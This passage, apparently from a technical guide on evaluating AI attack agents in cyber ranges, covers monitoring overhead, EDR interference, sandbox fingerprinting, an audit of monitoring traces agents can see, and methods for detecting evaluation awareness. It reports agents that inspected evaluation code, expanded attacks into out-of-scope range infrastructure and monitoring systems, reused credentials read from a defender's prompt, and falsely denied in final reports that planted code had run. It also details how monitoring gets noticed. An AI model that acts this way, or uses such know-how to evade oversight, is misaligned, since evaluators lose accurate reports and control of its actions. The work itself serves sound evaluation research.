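The six-point figure does not transfer to a range, because it comes from removing limits completely, while a recorder takes a small part of a fixed allowance. Coding agents also use memory to install and build software, whereas the attack machine in a range usually has its tools already. But Anthropic's tasks each ran in one container, and a range has many machines. If a recorder exhausts a target's memory, it may crash the service that the agent needs to attack, and the agent cannot prevent this by using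 a leaner method. An effect is therefore most likely in a range whose machines have only the minimum memory.

### Why no significant slowdown does not mean no slowdown

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) tested whether their monitoring system slowed real agents down. For nine combinations of model and task, they recorded system calls with auditd, converted the records with laurel, and logged network traffic with Zeek. For three more tasks, they used the security monitor Falco, running on eBPF. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times with monitoring and ten times without, for 240 runs in all.

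None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference in running time (p was 0.16 or higher). In eight of them, the median time was lower with monitoring. Monitoring cannot speed up an agent, so Bühler and colleagues attributed this to chance. The agents' running times varied greatly even under identical conditions, with a standard deviation between 7% and 85% of the median.

Differences that look large could easily be noise. The median time for one task was 141 seconds with Falco and 107 seconds without it, a 32% increase. On another task, the median was 30% shorter with auditd, laurel and Zeek. With ten runs per condition, neither difference could be distinguished from chance. Bühler and colleagues calculated that detecting differences of the size they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition.

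A standard approximation shows where such numbers come from. Let d be the true difference in average time divided by the standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about this many runs per condition:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

In this formula, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For the 3% loss in the ten-host range, the result depends heavily on how much the runs vary:

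| Standard deviation of running time | d | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 7% of the average | 0.43 | about 85 |
| 30% | 0.10 | about 1,570 |
| 85% | 0.035 | about 12,600 |

With ten runs per condition and a standard deviation of 30%, the test had a good chance of detecting only slowdowns of nearly 40% or more. The experiment therefore shows that the overhead was small compared with the variation between runs, but not that it was zero. The range of 30 to 18,200 runs does not establish how many would be needed to detect the true overhead, because the observed differences were mostly noise.

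Bühler and colleagues conclude that the overhead is unlikely to affect an agent in practice. That is reasonable for total running time, but less safe for a range with a 300-second limit on each command, where a slowdown too small to see in the total can still make one important scan fail. Their auditd rules also left out many frequent system calls, so a more thorough recorder could add more overhead. Scripted benchmarks of individual commands work better for estimating time, and the evaluator can convert their results with f × s.

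The experiment also measured only time, not whether monitored agents chose different commands or solved fewer tasks. If an agent had noticed auditd and switched to another method that took just as long, the comparison would have found no difference. AgentSpy has a measure of how similar two runs are, but does not use it to compare agents with and without monitoring.

### Security tools that act during the test

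EDR software can change a result by blocking the attack, even if it uses little processor time. Prinos and Brush (2026) describe this problem in detail in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*. They wanted to compare two AI agents that defend a network by choosing security settings. Their range had eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial EDR product. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing tool made by their company, Horizon3.ai. They ran 20 attacks over nine days.

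Defender has rules that an administrator can switch on, but it also has an automatic response system that can cut off user accounts and isolate machines. With none of the optional rules switched on, this system produced 111 blocking events during a baseline attack on 18 May and 991 during another two days later, with the same configuration. It also began using types of block that had not appeared before.

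Part of the problem was that one test affected the next. In early trials, alerts from previous attacks accumulated until Defender classed the machines as high-risk. It then cut off accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's actions so early that several attacks in a row produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush then cleared old alerts, released isolated machines and reset risk scores between runs. After they introduced the full clean-up, the next two baselines had only 2 and 71 blocking events. But the count still rose from 71 to 924 in one later trial, although the defending agent had switched on no protective rule.

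NodeZero does not take exactly the same path each time, so some of these changes may reflect different attacks. It is also not a language-model agent like those discussed here. Even so, an evaluator who installs an EDR product only for its logs could still be misled. If one model attacks the ten-host range on Monday and another on Wednesday, the second may face much stronger defences, and its lower score would then look like a lack of skill. Restoring the virtual machines from a clean copy may not solve this, because the product can keep alerts and risk scores in the vendor's cloud.

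The logs were also an incomplete record of the interference. Defender reports some rule events only once an hour for each process, so a single entry can stand for many blocks. NodeZero's own records contained 15 actions that the security software appeared to have stopped, and two of them had no matching block in Defender's data. An evaluator should therefore compare the product's list of blocks with the failures in the agent's transcript, including any lost connections or accounts that suddenly stopped working. Prinos and Brush note that switching off the automatic response would isolate the performance of the agent they were testing but make the network less like a real company's. That loss of realism matters little to an evaluator who only wants the security software to record activity. If the defences are meant to be part of the test, the evaluator needs to report what they did in each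 run alongside the score.

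## Finding the signs of monitoring that an agent could see

A recorder that neither slows nor blocks an attack can still change it if the agent notices the recorder and reacts. Malware analysts have faced a similar problem for about twenty years. To learn what a suspicious program does, they run it in a sandbox, which in their field means an isolated machine fitted with recorders. Some malware first checks for signs of analysis. If it finds them, it may exit, wait until the analysis is over or imitate ordinary software, and the analysts may then judge it safe. In *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques*, Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues (2018) call this check fingerprinting, and they call a sandbox more transparent the fewer signs of analysis it shows.

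### From virtual hardware to missing software

Malware first detected sandboxes by looking for signs of virtual hardware. Most sandboxes are virtual machines, whose drivers, network adapters or processor labels may contain the name of the virtualisation software. When analysts removed or changed these labels, malware authors turned to timing, because some operations take longer on a virtual or closely monitored machine. Analysts then made emulation more accurate and built sandboxes on physical computers.

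Sandboxes also had recognisable features. In 2016, researchers submitted a program called *SandPrint* to malware analysis services. It reported the features of each machine it ran on, which exposed 76 sandboxes, and a classifier trained on those features could reliably tell sandboxes from normal systems. Many of the sandboxes had unusually little memory or disk space, and some renamed every file before running it.

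Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017), in *Spotless Sandboxes*, asked whether malware could still recognise a sandbox whose operators had hidden every recorder and corrected every odd setting. They looked for wear, meaning the traces that build up when somebody uses a computer. A sandbox has little of it because its operators restore a clean copy after each analysis. The researchers compared 270 computers in real use with 98 sandbox systems from 16 sources and 22 fresh installations of Windows. These are some of their average figures:

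| Trace | Used computers | Sandboxes | Fresh installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running processes | 94 | 35 | 41 |
| Events in the system log | 27,000 | 8,000 | 334 |
| Files in the recycle bin | 109 | 3 | 0 |
| Different web addresses visited | 28,000 | 14 | 2 |
| Recent entries in the network-name cache | 151 | 4 | 3 |
| Days since the first event in the system log | 370 | 1,700 | 0 |

The researchers trained a simple decision tree on half of the sandbox data and tested it on the other half, where it separated sandboxes from used computers with 92.86% accuracy. The sandboxes were less varied than the number of sources suggests, since 50 of the 98 belonged to one search engine's crawlers. The work was also a demonstration, not a study of what malware was doing.

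The last row of the table shows that the sandboxes' logs went back further than those of the used computers but contained fewer events. Miramirkhani and colleagues found that many traces grow with a system's age, so a machine with faked wear can look wrong if its traces don't fit together, even if each is plausible alone. A cyber range that restores a three-year-old disk image before every run may have the same mismatch.

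But these figures are a poor target for most machines in a range, because they come from used personal computers, mostly belonging to people who do paid online tasks. A real file server has no browsing history, so adding one to a file server in the range would make it less convincing. The logs, installed updates and temporary files of another server are a better standard.

Missing AI software is the newest proposed clue that a computer is a sandbox. In *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) searched 284 open-source AI projects for traces the software leaves on a computer, such as settings folders, stored models and open network ports. They then checked for 450 of these traces on seven sandbox platforms and on three Windows computers with AI tools installed. Twelve traces appeared on the real computers but on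 none of the sandboxes.

The older checks for virtual machines no longer worked. The sandboxes triggered between 1.9% and 7.6% of the 269 checks, and the real computers triggered more, 9.1% on average. Many of the false alarms on the real computers came from virtualisation features that Windows 11 switches on by default.

To confirm that the AI software caused the difference, Sui and colleagues installed it on a clean computer in 214 steps, repeating their checks along the way. The share of traces present from a larger list of more than 4,000 rose from 0.6% to 17.8%, while the result of the virtual-machine checks barely changed. The clean computer had none of the twelve telling traces before the first installation, so their absence can't distinguish a sandbox from a real computer whose owner doesn't use AI tools. Sui and colleagues know of no malware that uses these checks.

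### How much malware reacts

Estimates of how much malware tries to evade analysis differ enormously, mainly because researchers have counted different things. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, reviewed earlier estimates and then made their own, which gives the last two rows here:

| Date | Samples | What the researchers counted | Share |
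|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 6,900 | Less malicious behaviour under a debugger or in a virtual machine | 40% |
| 2009 | 901,294 | Checks aimed at one particular sandbox | 0.03% |
| 2012 | 883 | Checks for virtual machines | 81.4% |
| 2017 | 7,006 | Checks for tools that insert recording code into a program | 15.6% |
| Malware from 2016 | about 17,100 | Any of 49 techniques | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2020 | about 18,300 | Any of 49 techniques | 40.4% |

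Maffia and colleagues collected 183,340 Windows programs, including a comparison group of harmless ones, and 8.4% of the harmless programs used at least one of the techniques. Their tool recognised evasive checks and, where necessary, returned false answers so that the program would keep running and reveal any further checks. The rise looks smaller over a longer period. *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) examined 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019 and found an increase of 12% over the decade.

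The tool could recognise 53 techniques, but Maffia and colleagues left four out of the count after an experiment that is also relevant to AI agents. They took 10,000 samples that used common checks and ran each one twice, changing what the check would find. For the four most common checks, which included the position of the mouse pointer and the number of processors, about 92% of samples behaved the same both times. Many programs read these values for ordinary reasons, such as deciding where to open a menu. For three checks that look for a debugger, only 4% behaved the same. The figures for checks of free disk space and memory were 33% and 26%. A program may therefore read a revealing value without using it, and the only way to find out is to change the value and run the program again.

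More recent malware still behaves differently in virtual machines. For *SHADOWBOX* (2025), Zandi, Rampersaud and Kharraz ran 79,544 samples from June 2022 to December 2024 on both physical and virtual machines. About 75% of the files that the malware created appeared only on the physical machines, and 17% only on the virtual ones. Some of this difference may not be evasion, because malware that downloads files can receive different files on each run. The researchers did find that 9,254 samples read the processor's clock directly and 1,187 asked Windows for details of the hardware. But as Maffia and colleagues' experiment showed, reading such a value doesn't prove that the program acted on it.

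Industry data also suggest that evasion is common. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Red Report 2026 Shows Attackers Favor Stealth Over Disruption* says that evasion of virtual machines and sandboxes rose sharply in the security company Picus's data for 2025, becoming the fourth most common attack technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Digital Parasite” Warning as Attackers Favor Stealth for Extortion* describes an example from the same Picus report, an information-stealing program called LummaC2. The program analyses mouse movement to estimate whether a person is using the computer, and stays inactive if it classifies its environment as a sandbox.

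Evasion can also spoil later work that relies on the recordings. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) reports that evasive malware tends to leave short records in sandboxes. The evidence suggests that detectors trained on those records learned to treat a short record as a sign of malware, a rule that failed on ordinary computers. A detector trained on telemetry from a cyber range could fail in a similar way if the AI agents had behaved unusually there.

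### Why hiding everything is impractical

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007) argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that it is impractical to build a virtual machine that looks exactly like a physical one. Makers of virtualisation software want ordinary programs to run correctly and fast, and most programs work even if the combination of hardware is implausible. VMware's product at the time always imitated the same old chipset, so a virtual machine could appear to have two AMD processors and 8 gigabytes of memory on an Intel motherboard from the 1990s.

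Better imitation would not remove the differences in timing. Virtualisation slows some operations and speeds up others. Reading from a device might take a hundred processor cycles on physical hardware but only one when the device is virtual. To hide this, the software would have to falsify the clock so that every operation appeared to take the right time relative to the others. Doing this fully would mean simulating the whole computer cycle by cycle, which has made programs run about 25,000 times slower. At that rate, a four-hour run in a range would take more than 11 years. A program with a network connection could still detect the false clock by comparing it with the time outside.

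This argument assumes an opponent who looks for differences and measures them. It is also about virtualisation software, not recorders. But a recorder's overhead leaves traces too, so an evaluator can't expect to make a heavily recorded range undetectable.

Garfinkel and colleagues also argued that this may not matter much, because companies were moving their servers to virtual machines and malware that refused to run on them would miss valuable targets. Later evidence partly supports this prediction. In Maffia and colleagues' data, a check for the network adapter of VirtualBox, a common virtualisation program, was the most frequent technique in 2016 and 2017 but had dropped out of the top 20 by 2020. Sandbox evasion as a whole did not decline, since malware can look for small disks or a motionless mouse instead. A range, too, is best compared with a real target that has its own monitoring.

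### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Malware authors add checks to avoid analysis. The 40% figure for 2020 reflects those authors' choices, so it cannot be used to predict how many AI agents would react to a recorder. An agent in a cyber range has usually been told only to attack the network. That instruction gives it no reason to behave harmlessly when it finds a monitor, although a model could have other reasons to act differently in a test.

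Malware and agents also come across signs in different ways. Malware typically runs a few narrow checks and responds to each result in a fixed way. At least half of Maffia and colleagues' evasive samples used only one technique. Because the response is automatic, false signs can trigger it too. In *Evasive Windows Malware*, Herzog, Viet Triem Tong and colleagues (2020) planted false signs of analysis to make malware stop, and report success with 14 of the 18 samples they tried.

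An AI agent may come across a recorder during ordinary reconnaissance and then reason in words about what it has found. According to Afianian and colleagues, changing a debugger's process name is enough to defeat some of malware's checks. The same change might not mislead an agent, which could work out an unfamiliar program's purpose from its settings or its connection to a log server. An agent can also mistake a backup program for a monitor. Analysts can read malware's code to learn which signs it will react to, but they have no equivalent method for an agent.

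These differences affect which signs an agent is likely to notice. Precise timing checks need a purpose-built program, which an agent has little reason to write during an ordinary attack. The agent is more likely to notice a lack of wear, because intruders search documents, saved passwords and login records, and an unused machine has little or nothing in those places. For example, an agent looking for data to steal may notice that a company's file server holds nothing of value, which is a sign of a test.

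Agents may also find signs of monitoring later in a run. In Maffia and colleagues' malware samples, the first evasive check had a 47% chance of coming in the first tenth of the running time. An agent reaches new machines throughout a run, and can see more of each one once it has higher privileges. It might therefore work normally for two hours in the ten-host range and then find a recorder on the seventh machine.

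### What each layer leaves in view

Zandi and colleagues compare the main ways of recording activity on Windows. Some tools insert code into the program they watch, which the program can detect by checking whether its own functions have changed. Event Tracing for Windows, the system's built-in recorder, inserts no code, but other programs can list the tools using it, which may include security products. A recorder in the hypervisor runs outside the operating system, but programs can still detect the virtual hardware and slower instructions. The researchers' own system uses a recorder inside the kernel, which does not insert code into other programs or otherwise alter them.

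One kernel recorder has been described as leaving few traces, but that description assumes the attacker never gains administrator rights. In a cyber range, gaining those rights is often one of the attack's goals, and an administrator can usually list the drivers and services that make up a kernel recorder. Evaluators therefore need to judge separately how visible the monitoring is at each level of access the agent might reach.

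These studies all concern Windows, but what an agent can see on Linux also depends on its access. With the usual settings, an ordinary account can see running processes and the names of loaded kernel modules, but normally needs administrator rights to see the audit system's rules or the attached eBPF programs. Ordinary users can still detect an eBPF recorder if its logging program runs on the same machine, because that program appears in the process list. If the range runs its hosts as containers, the logging program can run outside them, and a process list taken inside a container will not normally show it.

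Commercial security products are easy to see. Herzog and colleagues examined seven antivirus products and found that each left one to four recognisable folders and one to nine recognisable process names. Because real companies run the same products, finding one is only weak evidence of a test.

A switch that copies packets leaves nothing on the machines whose traffic it records. Decrypting the traffic, however, usually involves placing a proxy (an intermediary server) between the two ends of a connection. The proxy has to present its own certificate in place of the real one, and any program that connects through it can read that certificate. Because some companies also inspect traffic this way, the important detail is whose name is on the certificate. If the server that collects the logs is connected to the range's own network, a scan will also find it as an eleventh host.

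### An audit procedure

An audit aims to list the signs of monitoring that the agent could see on each machine, what access it would need to see them, and whether a real target would show the same signs.

1. List every recorder, the programs and files that each one installs, and the accounts and network connections it uses. Include the harness and the tools that built the range, since they often leave the names that reveal a test.

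2. Build two copies of each type of machine from the same disk image, one without instrumentation. Add the recorders to the other copy one at a time and note what changes, as Sui and colleagues did with AI software. This finds traces that nobody would think to look for. In their experiment, 719 of the 735 traces present at the end were Python packages, many of which other software had brought with it. A recorder may likewise install libraries that are more conspicuous than the recorder itself.

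3. Sort the changes into classes: processes, files, kernel state, certificates, log traffic, delays and names that reveal a test. Add lack of wear as a separate class, because it would be present even without a recorder.

4. Examine the machine from another host, then from an ordinary account, and finally as an administrator. For each sign, note the lowest level of access that reveals it. A folder's name may be visible to everyone even though only an administrator can open it.

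5. Compare the result with real machines that do the same job and have normal company monitoring. Use more than one. Sui and colleagues' three reference computers had identical hardware, but the share of the 450 AI traces present on them ranged from 1.8% to 10.0%. A single reference machine could make an ordinary feature look suspicious.

6. Label each sign as evidence of monitoring, evidence of a test, or neither. Then concentrate on the signs that a real target would not show. Maffia and colleagues took a similarly selective approach. Their tool recognised 53 techniques but countered only 17, because most of the others could not have detected anything in their system, and each countermeasure would have slowed the analysis.

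The audit should examine the machines during a run. A log connection that carries almost no traffic on an idle server may carry much more when the agent starts a large file search, and a recorder's temporary files may appear only under heavy load.

### One host worked through

Take the file server in the ten-host range, a Linux virtual machine with its own kernel. An eBPF recorder runs on it with administrator rights, and a second program, the log forwarder, sends the records across the range's network to a collection server. A virtual switch copies the file server's packets, and the hypervisor briefly pauses the machine every ten minutes to save its memory. The agent arrives with a stolen password for an ordinary account and may later become an administrator. The audit might produce this table:

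| Source | Class | What the audit finds | Lowest access needed | Would a real file server show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Processes | The logging program and the log forwarder | Ordinary account | Yes for common products; no for a research tool |
| Recorder | Files | A program folder | Ordinary account | Yes for common products |
| Recorder | Files | Settings that mention the stages of the planned attack | Administrator | No |
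| Recorder | Kernel state | Attached eBPF programs | Administrator | Often, because some commercial monitors use eBPF |
| Recorder | Delays | Slower file searches | Ordinary account | Yes; a busy server is also slow |
| Log forwarder | Certificates | A certificate issued in the evaluator's name | Another host, if it can connect to the collection server | A certificate, yes; that name, no |
| Log forwarder | Log traffic | A constant connection to the collection server | Ordinary account | Yes; many companies collect logs centrally |
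| Packet copying | None | Nothing on the file server | — | — |
| Hypervisor | Kernel state | Drivers for virtual hardware | Ordinary account | Yes; many company servers are virtual |
| Hypervisor | Delays | A short pause every ten minutes | Another host | Pauses, yes; such a regular pattern, probably not |
| Range builder | Names that reveal a test | A machine name that contains the run number | Another host | No |
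| Range builder | Lack of wear | No logins before the day of the test; files all created within an hour | Ordinary account for the files; sometimes administrator for the logins | No |

The machine name deserves more attention than the recorder's process, which an evaluator would probably worry about first. If the process belongs to a common product, it could also appear on a real server. A real company would have no reason to use the machine name, and the agent can read it from another host before breaking into the file server. The settings file is as revealing as the name, but the agent can open it only after becoming an administrator.

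Two of the clearest signs of a test, the machine name and the lack of signs of past use, come from the way the evaluator built the range, so they would remain even if every recorder were switched off. The certificate and the settings file come from the monitoring tools, but they reveal a test only because of what the evaluator wrote in them.

The agent's Kali machine needs a separate table. The agent has administrator rights there, so it could immediately see the recorder's settings and the attached eBPF programs. Even a product that looks ordinary on the file server would look odd on an attacker's own computer.

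## Checking whether agents notice the instrumentation

An audit cannot show whether an agent saw a sign of monitoring during a run or how it interpreted the sign, so an evaluator has to review the run afterwards. The transcript is the place to start, because it contains the text that reached the model. Operating-system telemetry may show that the agent listed the processes on the file server, but if the harness cut the output short, the model may never have received the log forwarder's name.

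The evaluator can search the returned output for every name in the audit table and then look at what the agent did and wrote next. For the file server in the ten-host range, the evidence supports different conclusions:

| What the evaluator finds | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The log forwarder's name in output returned to the model | The agent had a chance to notice it |
| A command that opens the forwarder's settings | The agent took an interest in it, for whatever reason |
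| A remark that the server sends its logs to a security team | The agent recognised monitoring |
| A remark that the certificate carries an evaluator's name, so this must be a test | The agent recognised a test |
| The name in the output and no reaction | Nothing either way |

### What agents write

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when placed in simulated jobs as coding assistants inside an AI company. A language model scanned the transcripts for any mention of being tested, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% of cases when it answered without a separate reasoning stage and in 36.3% with one. The figures for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%.

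These rates count mentions of a test, including hypothetical ones, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real, so the rates don't show how often the models believed they were being tested. Counting this loosely would cause more trouble in a cyber range, where a competent attacker worries about defenders anyway. An agent that writes "there may be endpoint protection here" could be repeating general advice about intrusions. The evaluator should count such remarks separately from remarks about a recorder that is actually on the machine.

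Automatic scans also produce many false alarms when the thing they look for is rare. Suppose agents remark on a recorder in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the scanner catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 18 genuine cases and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the flags are correct. Reading the flagged transcripts removes the false alarms, but somebody also has to read a random sample of the unflagged ones to find out what the scanner missed. Even if 100 of those contain no relevant remark, the true rate among all the unflagged transcripts could still be about 3%.

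Searching for statements about being tested works only if the model writes its thoughts where the evaluator can read them. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in AISI's study, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning, and it wrote less than the other models when it used tools. Its rate of zero therefore can't be compared with the rates for the Claude models, whose full reasoning they could read.

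### What agents inspect

Commands can reveal an interest in the monitoring that the agent never mentions. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) classified both the commands and the statements of agents in 90 trials with 15 models. Each agent had a simple data-processing task in a folder that also contained a trap. The trap was a Python file with the same name as a module (a piece of ready-made code) that comes with Python. If Python searched that folder first, it loaded the planted file instead of the real module. The file wrote a harmless marker to the disk and then passed control to the real module, so the task continued normally.

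The planted code ran in 23 of the 45 trials where the agent's own code would usually load the module by name, and in 39 of the 45 where another library would load it in the background.

Yang and colleagues kept two records of each trial. The test platform logged the agent's text, commands and output, while a monitor outside the agent's environment logged every change to the files. Automatic rules assigned initial yes-or-no codes, such as whether the agent read the planted file. The researchers then compared these codes with separate manual coding and settled the disagreements.

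One of the codes marks agents that inspected the evaluation environment by reading evaluation logs, the folders used to check the answer, running processes, stored program files or the code of the program that watched for file changes. In the example given, an agent read that program's code and the startup scripts "to understand how completion is verified". Agents could evidently read some of the watcher code from inside the environment, although the monitor itself ran outside it.

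The agent in this example wanted to know how its work would be checked, which is a different concern from being watched. The code also applies to an agent that only listed the running processes, so its frequency would not measure how often agents notice recorders. Listing processes is a normal part of an attack in a range, so an evaluator there would need narrower codes. Opening the recorder's settings is better evidence that an agent noticed it than seeing its name in a list, but the agent may still only be looking for passwords.

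OpenAI's models have shown similar behaviour. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a training run in which the models searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and inspected network and system settings. OpenAI's account doesn't conclude that the models had recognised a test. An agent trying hard to solve a task may search everywhere, including where an evaluator keeps the answers.

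Looking at commands also misses cases where an agent notices the instrumentation without taking any extra action. An agent may recognise a recorder in an ordinary process list and carry on. If a script does the inspecting, the inspection may appear only in operating-system telemetry and not in the transcript. A heavily recorded run therefore provides more evidence of inspection than a run with only a transcript. To compare the two fairly, the evaluator has to count only the inspections that appear in each run's transcript.

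### When the monitoring becomes a target

Monitoring systems often hold passwords and can control many machines, which gives an attacking agent another reason to examine them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* analyses tool use in four experiments, and in three of them the attacker used the monitoring system for its own purposes. In one of the three, an AI defender had changed the network's passwords but left the default ones on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in, searched the stored records and found a new administrator password among the defender's commands, which the system had recorded.

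When the attacker could not reach its intended targets, it widened the attack to the range's own infrastructure, including the cloud platform that hosted the machines, the management network and the defender's computer. The researchers had not planned for this, so they added a rule to the attacker's prompt that put these systems out of scope. An agent can learn from such a rule that the systems exist, though human penetration testers receive similar rules when they attack real companies.

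The other behaviour came from a mistake in the set-up. The attacker and the defender shared a management host, and the attacker had access to the files on it. It read the defender's prompt, which contained administrator credentials for the monitoring system and all the machines under the defender's control. The attacker used these credentials to get around the defences. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines with separate file systems.

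A search for remarks about being watched could miss an episode like this, because an agent can read a file and use the passwords in it without commenting on what the monitoring is for. A record of the files it opened would show the access, but not whether the agent took the monitoring system for a company's ordinary defences or for part of a test. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* doesn't try to settle that question.

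### Asking the model afterwards

The evaluator can also question the model after the run. In post-hoc questioning, Souly and colleagues loaded a finished transcript into the model's context, as if the model had just completed the work, and asked whether the transcript came from an evaluation. In pairwise comparison, they showed the model two transcripts in random order and asked which was more likely to be from an evaluation. They used eight wordings of this second question, none of which listed strategies for telling the transcripts apart.

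Both methods can reveal suspicions that the model did not write down during the run. But the question prompts the model to consider whether it was being tested, so a correct answer shows that it can recognise a test when asked, not that it noticed one while working. The answers also need a baseline, because a model may call real work an evaluation too. If a model answers "yes, I was monitored" after 35% of runs with a recorder and 30% of runs without one, only the 5-point difference could be due to the recorder.

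In long runs, an agent may lose its record of what it noticed. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, sessions of more than eight hours came close to filling the model's context, and the harness replaced earlier messages with summaries. The summaries left out passwords and scan results, so the agent repeated work it had already done. They could also leave out an agent's remark about a recorder. Reloading the full transcript would restore the remark, but the model would then read it with the evaluator's question in mind.

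Agents' own accounts can also be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' study, the planted code ran in 62 trials. The agents expressed some awareness of the risk in 46 of these, but mentioned the problem in only 13 of their final reports. In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, in one case after 19 recorded executions. Nobody had asked these agents directly about the file, and they might have answered more fully if asked. Even so, the false denials are a good reason for evaluators to check an agent's answers against an independent record.

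### Separating the task from the environment

Even clear proof that an agent recognised a test doesn't show that the instrumentation revealed it. Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evaluation awareness: task-driven, which comes from what the model has to do, and environment-driven, which comes from the setting, such as an unconvincing user or tool output that looks fake. Instrumentation can cause only the environment-driven kind. An agent told to take over a company's network might suspect a test from the instruction alone, before seeing any machines.

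To separate clues in the task from clues in the environment, AISI started with real sessions in which its own staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A language model summarised each session as a task, and the researchers ran those tasks in their simulated environment, where another model played the user and made up the tools' output. Because the real and simulated sessions involved the same kinds of task, any clue that distinguished them had to come mainly from the environment. A third set of transcripts came from the sabotage scenarios, which differed from the real sessions in both task and environment.

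In pairwise comparisons on the ordinary tasks, most of the models did slightly worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But in the sabotage scenarios, the models could still tell the tests from real work. Their explanations often cited the tasks' high stakes and sensitive subjects, which improving the environment would not change.

The environment did matter in another comparison. Souly and colleagues built their simulation by adding realistic copies of Claude Code's tools and instructions to Petri, an open-source testing tool. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage transcripts from this simulation with those from the original Petri, it picked the original Petri transcripts as more like a test 74% of the time.

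An evaluator could use pairwise comparison on a range by showing a model transcripts of the same attack with and without a recorder. The number of pairs determines how much a result means. With n pairs, a model that guesses will usually score within this distance of 50%:

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

Guessing would usually produce a score within about 14 percentage points of 50% for 50 pairs, and within about 10 points for 100. A score of 62% would be compatible with guessing for 50 pairs but not for 100. A score far below 50% would also be a warning, because it would mean that the transcripts differ in some way that consistently leads the model to the wrong answer.

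AISI's near-chance result does not show that instrumentation in a cyber range is hard to notice. The tests covered three Claude models, but not GPT-5, in coding sessions with simulated tool output. The researchers compared real work with simulated work and did not add or remove a recorder. An agent in a range, by contrast, explores real machines and may find a settings file that describes the planned attack. Some signs of a test, such as the machine name, are also unrelated to the recorders.

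The evaluator should record what prompted each remark an agent makes about being tested. In Yang and colleagues' study, one agent suggested that it was in "a benchmark testing whether agent can resist a malicious xml.py trap". That remark was prompted by the trap, which would have been there without any monitoring. If an agent in the ten-host range says it is in a test because of the name on the log server's certificate, the evaluator can attribute the remark to the instrumentation. If the agent gives several reasons, the evaluator can't tell from the remark alone whether it would have reached the same conclusion without the certificate.

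Delays are harder to attribute to monitoring because a busy server can also be slow. Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha (2026) found in *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* that slow operations alone almost never led models to say they were being monitored.

Task-driven awareness does less harm when the test uses the same kinds of task as real use. Souly and colleagues point out that a model would then have the same suspicions in both settings, so the test would still represent its normal behaviour. For a range, an instruction typical of real attacks is therefore less of a problem than an environment that only an evaluator would build.

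### Recognition that is never put into words

None of these methods reliably detects an agent that recognises something and says nothing. In Yang and colleagues' trials, GPT-6 Astra never expressed any awareness of the risk, yet the planted code did not run in any of its six trials. It always started Python from outside the folder with the trap. It may have recognised the danger without saying so, or it may work that way by habit. The commands look the same in either case, so we can't tell from the record which explanation is right. Yang and colleagues caution that models differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal, and that a model may recognise a risk without mentioning it.

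The trials also show that agents can read a file without stating what it means. In 80 of the 90 trials, the agent read the planted file before its code had run. By the time the code first ran, or by the end if it never did, agents had identified the trap in writing in only 29 trials. In some of the other trials, agents described the file's odd behaviour or called it suspicious without explaining how Python would come to load it. Searching only for explicit explanations would miss these partial signs, while accepting any suspicion would count agents that had not understood the trap.

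When an agent notices the instrumentation also matters. The code ran in 62 trials. Agents had identified the trap by the first execution in 10 of these and by the end of the trial in 28, so in 18 trials they first mentioned it after the code had run. An evaluator who codes the whole run with a single "yes" could therefore attribute a choice to a recorder that the agent did not mention until an hour later. Recording the time of the first remark avoids the most obvious version of this mistake, though the agent may have recognised the recorder before mentioning it.

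If an evaluator discards every run in which the agent mentions a test, the remaining runs may still include agents that recognised the test without saying so. Discarding these runs also hides how often agents recognised the range as a test. In a post on auditing its models, Anthropic says it chose transcripts with no mention of a test for its main case studies, but calls the absence of such remarks "far from enough".

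Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its argument about misalignment. According to Kumari, Anthropic is also concerned that models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe, which would weaken the company's confidence that models cannot exploit gaps in the monitoring. Anthropic also acknowledges that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect. These warnings do not include an estimate of how many agents notice a recorder in a cyber range.

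Without access to the model's internal workings, an evaluator can detect an agent's unspoken recognition of the monitoring only if it changes what the agent does. An evaluator who finds no remarks about the monitoring and no commands that probe for it should therefore report "no visible signs of noticing" instead of "the agent did not notice".

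## Judging whether noticing changes the attack

Even when an agent has clearly noticed a recorder, an evaluator needs evidence that the agent then acted differently before calling the result an observer effect. The evaluator also has to work out whether the change raised or lowered the score.

### Possible reactions

The same sign of monitoring could lead to several reactions, which would bias the results in different directions:

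| Reaction | Example in the ten-host range | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Greater stealth | The agent scans slowly and avoids guessing passwords | Fewer steps within four hours, and fewer alerts |
| Avoiding a host | It leaves the file server alone because of the log forwarder | A lower score if the attack depends on that server; otherwise little change |
| Refusal | It stops and declines to continue | A lower score, or a smaller sample if the evaluator excludes refusals |
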